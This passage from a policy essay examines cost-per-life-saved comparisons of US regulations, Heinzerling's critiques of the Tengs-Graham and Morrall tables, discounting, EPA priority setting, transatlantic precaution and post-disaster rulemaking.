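In a second study, Tengs and John Graham, who had supervised the research at Harvard, examined 185 of the measures. They estimated that the country could have saved 60,200 more lives each year by spending the same money as efficiently as possible, or saved the same number of lives for $31.1 billion less. Graham told Congress that the existing pattern of spending amounted to "statistical murder", and in 2001 he took charge of the White House office that reviews federal rules.

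The gap between medicine and toxic substances is roughly what you would expect from the research on dread. Tengs's own summary for the NCPA, a think tank, gives the example of controls on radioactive emissions from phosphorus plants, which cost $2.8 million a year and saved at most one life a decade, or at least $28 million per life saved. But the researchers measured cost, not fear, and a rule can be expensive because the pollutant is hard to remove.

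### Rules that never existed

In *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform* (2002), Lisa Heinzerling, a law professor at Georgetown University, found that the EPA had put into force only 11 of the 90 environmental measures in the second study. It had rejected most of the others or never proposed them. The most expensive measure, at $99 billion per year of life saved, was a control on chloroform from paper mills that the agency never proposed. Another 31 were bans on particular asbestos products. The EPA never imposed ten of these bans, and a court overturned the rest.

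Tengs and Graham had nevertheless assumed that all but 20 of their 185 measures involved some spending. Much of the money they proposed to move from controlling toxic substances to better uses was therefore probably not being spent. Tengs replied that, according to the experts they had interviewed, some companies might have taken these measures without a law. That is hard to believe of measures that cost millions of dollars for each year of life saved.

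She also said that the research was never meant as a verdict on government regulation, and the figures support her. Better use of medicine would have saved more than half of the 60,200 lives, while moving money around within the EPA's programmes would have saved less than 2 per cent, or about 1,200. The popular claim that federal rules kill 60,000 Americans a year is therefore wrong even by the study's own numbers.

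Heinzerling also objects that the studies leave out illnesses that don't kill, damage to wildlife, and any deaths that nobody can estimate, which for toxic substances usually means all deaths except those from cancer. She also objects to the way they discount future lives. Economists treat $100 in 30 years as worth less than $100 today, because money invested now grows. Tengs and Graham discounted years of life in the same way, at 5 per cent a year. At that rate, a billion deaths in 500 years would count for less than one death today.

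Tengs defended discounting with a puzzle. If lives saved later counted as much as lives saved now, a government could always save more by investing its money and waiting, so it would never save anyone. Heinzerling answers that pollution does not wait, because an agency cannot go back in 30 years and prevent an exposure that happened today. She has the better of that exchange, but it does not settle whether to discount at all, and governments still do it. The rate makes an enormous difference to rules against cancer, which often appears decades after exposure:

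| Yearly rate | Who has used it | What 100 lives saved in 30 years count for today |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | White House guidance of 2023 | 55 |
| 3% | White House guidance of 2003, lower rate | 41 |
| 5% | Tengs and Graham | 23 |
| 7% | White House guidance of 2003, higher rate | 13 |
| 10% | John Morrall | 6 |

In January 2025, President Trump ordered a return to the 2003 guidance, which by itself made many rules against slow harms look less worthwhile.

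Morrall, an economist at the White House budget office, had published an even more influential table in 1986. It covers 44 federal rules, and *The Cost of Various Risk-Reducing Regulations per Life Saved* reproduces it. At the top is a 1967 rule on car steering columns, which saved 1,300 lives a year for $100,000 each, and at the bottom is a rule that cost $72 billion per life. Heinzerling, in *Regulatory costs of mythic proportions*, found that many of the costliest rules had never taken effect, and that Morrall had replaced some agencies' estimates of danger with lower ones. He also discounted future benefits, which reduced the benefit of a limit on arsenic in workplaces from 11.7 lives a year to about 0.35. Using the agencies' estimates without discounting, she found that all but two of the 44 rules cost less than $5 million per life, a figure well within the $3 million to $7 million range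 that economists then inferred from the extra pay workers demand for dangerous jobs.

Her figures can be challenged too, because agencies that want a rule have a reason to estimate its benefits generously. She accepts that neither set of numbers is simply true. Morrall (2003), in *Saving Lives*, answered that most of the specific criticisms rested on mistakes and misrepresentations. He extended the comparison to 76 rules the government issued between 1967 and 2001, and again found wide differences in the cost of saving a life. Rules to prevent accidents and heart disease saved lives more cheaply than rules to prevent cancer.

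Discounting explains only part of that difference. In Tengs's figures, the median toxic control costs about 150 times as much per year of life as the median medical measure. Removing a 5 per cent discount over 30 years would cut the toxic control's cost per year of life to about a quarter. Even if its uncounted benefits were also worth nine times its counted ones, it would still cost three or four times as much as the medical measure. The comparisons are therefore good evidence that the country was neglecting cheap ways to save lives in medicine and on the roads, but much weaker evidence that agencies routinely imposed absurdly expensive rules, because they had rejected many of the most expensive ones.

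### The EPA checks its own priorities

An agency can also go wrong by working on the wrong problems. In 1987 the EPA published *Unfinished Business*, in which about 75 of its managers and experts compared 31 environmental problems. Morgenstern (1987), in *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency*, describes the method. Four groups worked for nine months, each on one type of risk: cancer, other illness, damage to nature, and damage to property and the like. Where data ran out, they used their judgement. Richard Morgenstern, who ran the agency's policy analysis office, then set the rankings beside national polls and the agency's own efforts:

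| Problem | Public concern | Experts' ranking | EPA effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous waste sites | High | Medium or low | High |
| Indoor air pollution | Low | High for health | Low |
| Consumer products | Low | High for health | Low |
| Global warming | Low | High for nature and property, low for health | Low |

He concluded that the EPA's priorities were closer to public opinion than to the experts' estimates. The agency's Science Advisory Board, a panel of outside scientists, agreed in *Reducing Risk* (1990), according to the GAO.

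Public worry affected the EPA's budget mainly through Congress. The agency had to enforce nine major laws, many with fixed deadlines, and could not afford to meet them all. Morgenstern complained that nobody accepted "we were working on something more important" as an excuse, least of all a homeowner living near a waste dump. The spending may also have added to public worry, because a large federal programme to clean up dumps gives people a reason to think dumps are dangerous.

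The expert rankings do not show how much to spend on each danger. The groups looked at the danger that remained under existing rules, so factory pollution of rivers ranked low partly because the government was already controlling it. They did not ask what it would cost to reduce each danger. They also had little data, with reasonable figures for some 30 hazardous air pollutants and only guesses for hundreds or even thousands of others. Still, the public had exaggerated some problems out of fear and overlooked a very large one. In 1987 the experts saw a danger in global warming, which the public placed near the bottom of its list.

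### American and European rules

If public fear drives rules, a more fearful society should have stricter ones. Many people believe that Europe is more cautious than the United States, and they usually cite genetically modified food. The political scientist David Vogel argues that the United States was the stricter of the two until around 1990, when they changed places. The Regulatory Review gives the earlier American rules on pesticides, car emissions and ozone-depleting chemicals as examples.

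In *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States* (2005), Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues suspected that such arguments depend on which examples people choose. They collected lists of risks from 30 years of research, merged duplicates to get 2,878 risks, and drew 100 at random. For each risk in each year from 1970 to 2004, two researchers judged whether Europe or the United States had the stricter rule. They scored it +1 for Europe, −1 for the United States, and 0 for a tie or too little information, and gave less weight to judgements they were unsure of.

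The average over all risks and years was 0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero. The individual risks followed these patterns:

| Pattern, 1970–2004 | Number of risks |
|---|---|
| Equally strict throughout | 33 |
| Europe always stricter | 11 |
| United States always stricter | 9 |
| Shift towards greater European strictness | 21 |
| Shift towards greater American strictness | 14 |
| Back and forth, or other | 12 |

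Europe had become slightly stricter by 2004, but the change was equivalent to only three to six of the 100 risks switching sides.

The study has weak points. For 12 of the 33 ties, the researchers found no rules on either side, and their information on Europe in the 1970s was poor. They compared the rules as written, not how they were enforced. They counted each risk equally, so a difference over smoking would count no more than one over a minor hazard. The result is also no evidence that either side's rules were proportionate, because two governments can be equally strict and both be wrong. It does undermine the idea that national temperament decides how strict rules are.

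Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues replied to Vogel's book, which repeated his claim, in *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants* (2013). In their case studies, Europe had become more cautious about genetically modified food, toxic chemicals and climate change, and the United States about smoking, fine particles in the air, terrorism and mad cow disease. They trace the differences to particular crises, the public's responses to them, and the people and institutions in charge of each risk.

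### Rules made after disasters

That explanation again gives disasters a central role, but rules made after a disaster are not necessarily bad. In *Policy Shock* (2017), Wiener and other scholars compared the aftermath of oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises and found no standard reaction. Some governments created new agencies and strict rules, while others changed very little.

A disaster can also end a deadlock over an old problem. Before the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in 1989, Congress had argued for more than a decade about who should pay for oil spills. The following year it passed the Oil Pollution Act, which required new tankers to have double hulls. Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) uses the spill as an example of a focusing event. Legislators responded to the pictures of oil-covered birds by passing measures that others had been proposing for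 years.

Aviation is a good comparison because the public dreads air disasters more than almost anything else on Morrall's list. In June 1983, 23 people died when a fire broke out on an Air Canada jet that made an emergency landing near Cincinnati. In 1985 the FAA issued a rule on fire protection in cabins. By Morrall's figures, it was among the cheapest rules, saving 15 lives a year at $200,000 each, or $3 million a year. The airport security that followed the crash of TWA Flight 800 cost an estimated $400 million a year. Both disasters were frightening, but the fire had exposed a known weakness that engineers could fix, while the security measures were based on a guess about the cause.

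### Two ideas of proportion

In *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993), Stephen Breyer, a federal judge who later joined the Supreme Court, describes a lawsuit over a waste dump in New Hampshire. The site was a swamp, so no children were eating the soil, but it was already clean enough for them to eat small amounts on 70 days a year without significant harm. The government wanted one company to spend another $9.3 million to raise that to 245 days.

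Breyer blamed a vicious circle in which public alarm leads Congress to write rigid laws, and agencies fill the gaps in the science with cautious assumptions that cause more alarm. He wanted a small group of career officials, with experience in several agencies and in Congress, who could move money between programmes and would not have to respond to each new scare. Sunstein also wants to give experts more say and to use cost-benefit analysis as a check on panic. He accepts that governments should respond to citizens' values, but not to their factual mistakes.

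Slovic argues that experts make value choices too, often without noticing. His best example is American coal mining between 1950 and 1970. Accidental deaths per million tons of coal fell steadily, while deaths per thousand miners rose slightly, so mining became safer by the first measure and more dangerous by the second. Both measures are accurate, but someone responsible for the country's coal supply might prefer the first, and a miner's family the second.

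In a 2006 review of Sunstein's book *Laws of Fear*, titled *Fear of Democracy*, Kahan, Slovic and two colleagues argued that if people's views on guns or nuclear power express their cultural values, a panel of experts that overrules those views is taking a political decision away from citizens rather than correcting an error. Sunstein replied that cultural loyalty mostly works through ordinary mental shortcuts, such as relying on stories repeated by like-minded friends, and that a false belief about the number of deaths is false whoever holds it.

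Each side is right about different cases. Someone who fears nuclear power more than cars, while knowing that reactors kill few people in a normal year, has made no factual mistake. She gives more weight to catastrophes, and experts have no special authority to tell her not to. Values are a much harder way to explain the law students who would pay nowhere near ten times as much to avoid ten times the risk of cancer. They would presumably want to pay more for more protection if they saw the two choices side by side.

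Kahan's research also counts against his conclusion. If people's values shape what they believe about the facts, a majority may impose a rule on everyone else based on a false claim. But the same research applies to Breyer's officials, whose own values could shape their beliefs. The EPA's 75 experts had to fill large gaps with judgement, and they deliberately left out whether people had chosen a risk or had it imposed.

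Thomas (2012), in *Regressive Effects of Regulation*, a paper for the Mercatus Center, argues that rules against tiny risks make poor households buy protection that mainly richer people want. Her example is a proposal to require rear-view cameras in all new cars. Reversing drivers killed about 228 people a year, 44 per cent of them children under five. Cameras would prevent roughly 100 of these deaths for $2.7 billion, or about $200 a car. The cost per life saved would be $24 million, four times the value the government normally used. A poor family might prefer to spend the $200 on smoke detectors or better tyres.

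Her argument works less well for pollution. Heinzerling points out that poor people may be more vulnerable to toxic substances than the healthy workers scientists have usually studied, so they may gain the most from strict limits.

The cameras are a fair test of the two ideas of proportion. Many of the drivers were the children's own parents or relatives, a horror that a count of deaths leaves out. The proposal passed through the White House review office while Sunstein was running it, and the government completed the rule in 2014. On the numbers alone, the rule was too expensive. But officials had published its cost and expected benefits, so they were not swept along by fear. Economists have no special expertise in judging whether the extra horror justifies paying four times as much.

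### Reviews, expiry dates and second looks

Cost-benefit review is the most established remedy. American presidents since the 1970s have required agencies to analyse the costs and benefits of major rules, and the European Union began to do so in 2001. Some evidence suggests that it affects decisions. Resources' *When Is a Life Too Costly to Save* reports a study of the EPA's past choices, in which the agency was less likely to pick a standard if it cost more, and more likely if it saved more lives. Heinzerling also found that agencies rejected many of the worst rules on the famous lists because of their cost.

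The economists Broughel and Viscusi propose an additional check called a mortality risk test. Complying with a rule leaves people less money for better food, housing or medical care, so above some cost per life saved, a rule causes more deaths than it prevents. The test compares deaths with deaths, which avoids putting a price on life, but it still depends on an estimate of how much lost income shortens lives.

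Review can also block good rules. In 1991 a court overturned the EPA's general ban on asbestos, partly because it disagreed with the agency's cost-benefit analysis. Heinzerling wrote in 2002 that the agency had not banned any substance under that part of the law since the ruling. The EPA did not ban the last type of asbestos still entering the country until 2024. Requiring careful analysis protects people from hasty rules, but it also delays good ones, and the people who die during the delay seldom make the news. The requirement often does not apply to emergency rules and national security decisions, such as the ban on foreign drones.

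Expiry dates let a government act at once and reconsider later. Denmark's five-day ban on civilian drones worked this way. Congress gave the American ban on assault weapons a ten-year limit and did not renew it when it expired in 2004. Research for the Justice Department that year concluded that renewal would probably have a small effect on gun violence at best, but party politics would probably have prevented renewal whatever the research had found.

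Legislators often renew laws without examining them closely. Congress has repeatedly extended parts of the Patriot Act. In 2015, however, an expiry date gave critics the leverage to end the government's bulk collection of Americans' phone records. The deadline was useful because a leak had revealed the program two years earlier.

A fixed date may also bring a rule up for review after people have forgotten why they wanted it, because nothing happens when a safety rule works. Householders drop their earthquake insurance in a similar way. Legislators who reconsider a rule ten years after a disaster may be as complacent as those who passed it were frightened. This matters for nuclear power because in April 2025 Trump ordered several agencies that regulate energy, including the NRC, to put expiry dates in many of their rules.

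Re-evaluation means checking whether a rule did what its makers predicted. After leaving the EPA, Morgenstern studied 28 rules with Winston Harrington and Peter Nelson, and in 2000 they published a comparison of the expected and actual costs. The agencies had overestimated the total cost of 14 rules and underestimated the cost of three. One reason for the overestimates is that companies find cheaper ways to comply once they have to. The tables of cost per life saved are therefore less trustworthy, since they rely mostly on forecasts, and a rule that looks somewhat too expensive beforehand may turn out to be worth having.

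It is hard to check how many lives a rule saved. Australian researchers still disagree about the effect of a 1996 gun law, even though their country has good records of deaths. Agencies could make the task easier by recording the size of the problem before a rule starts, or by introducing the rule in some places earlier than in others. There is rarely time for either after a frightening incident, so the most rushed rules are often the hardest to evaluate.
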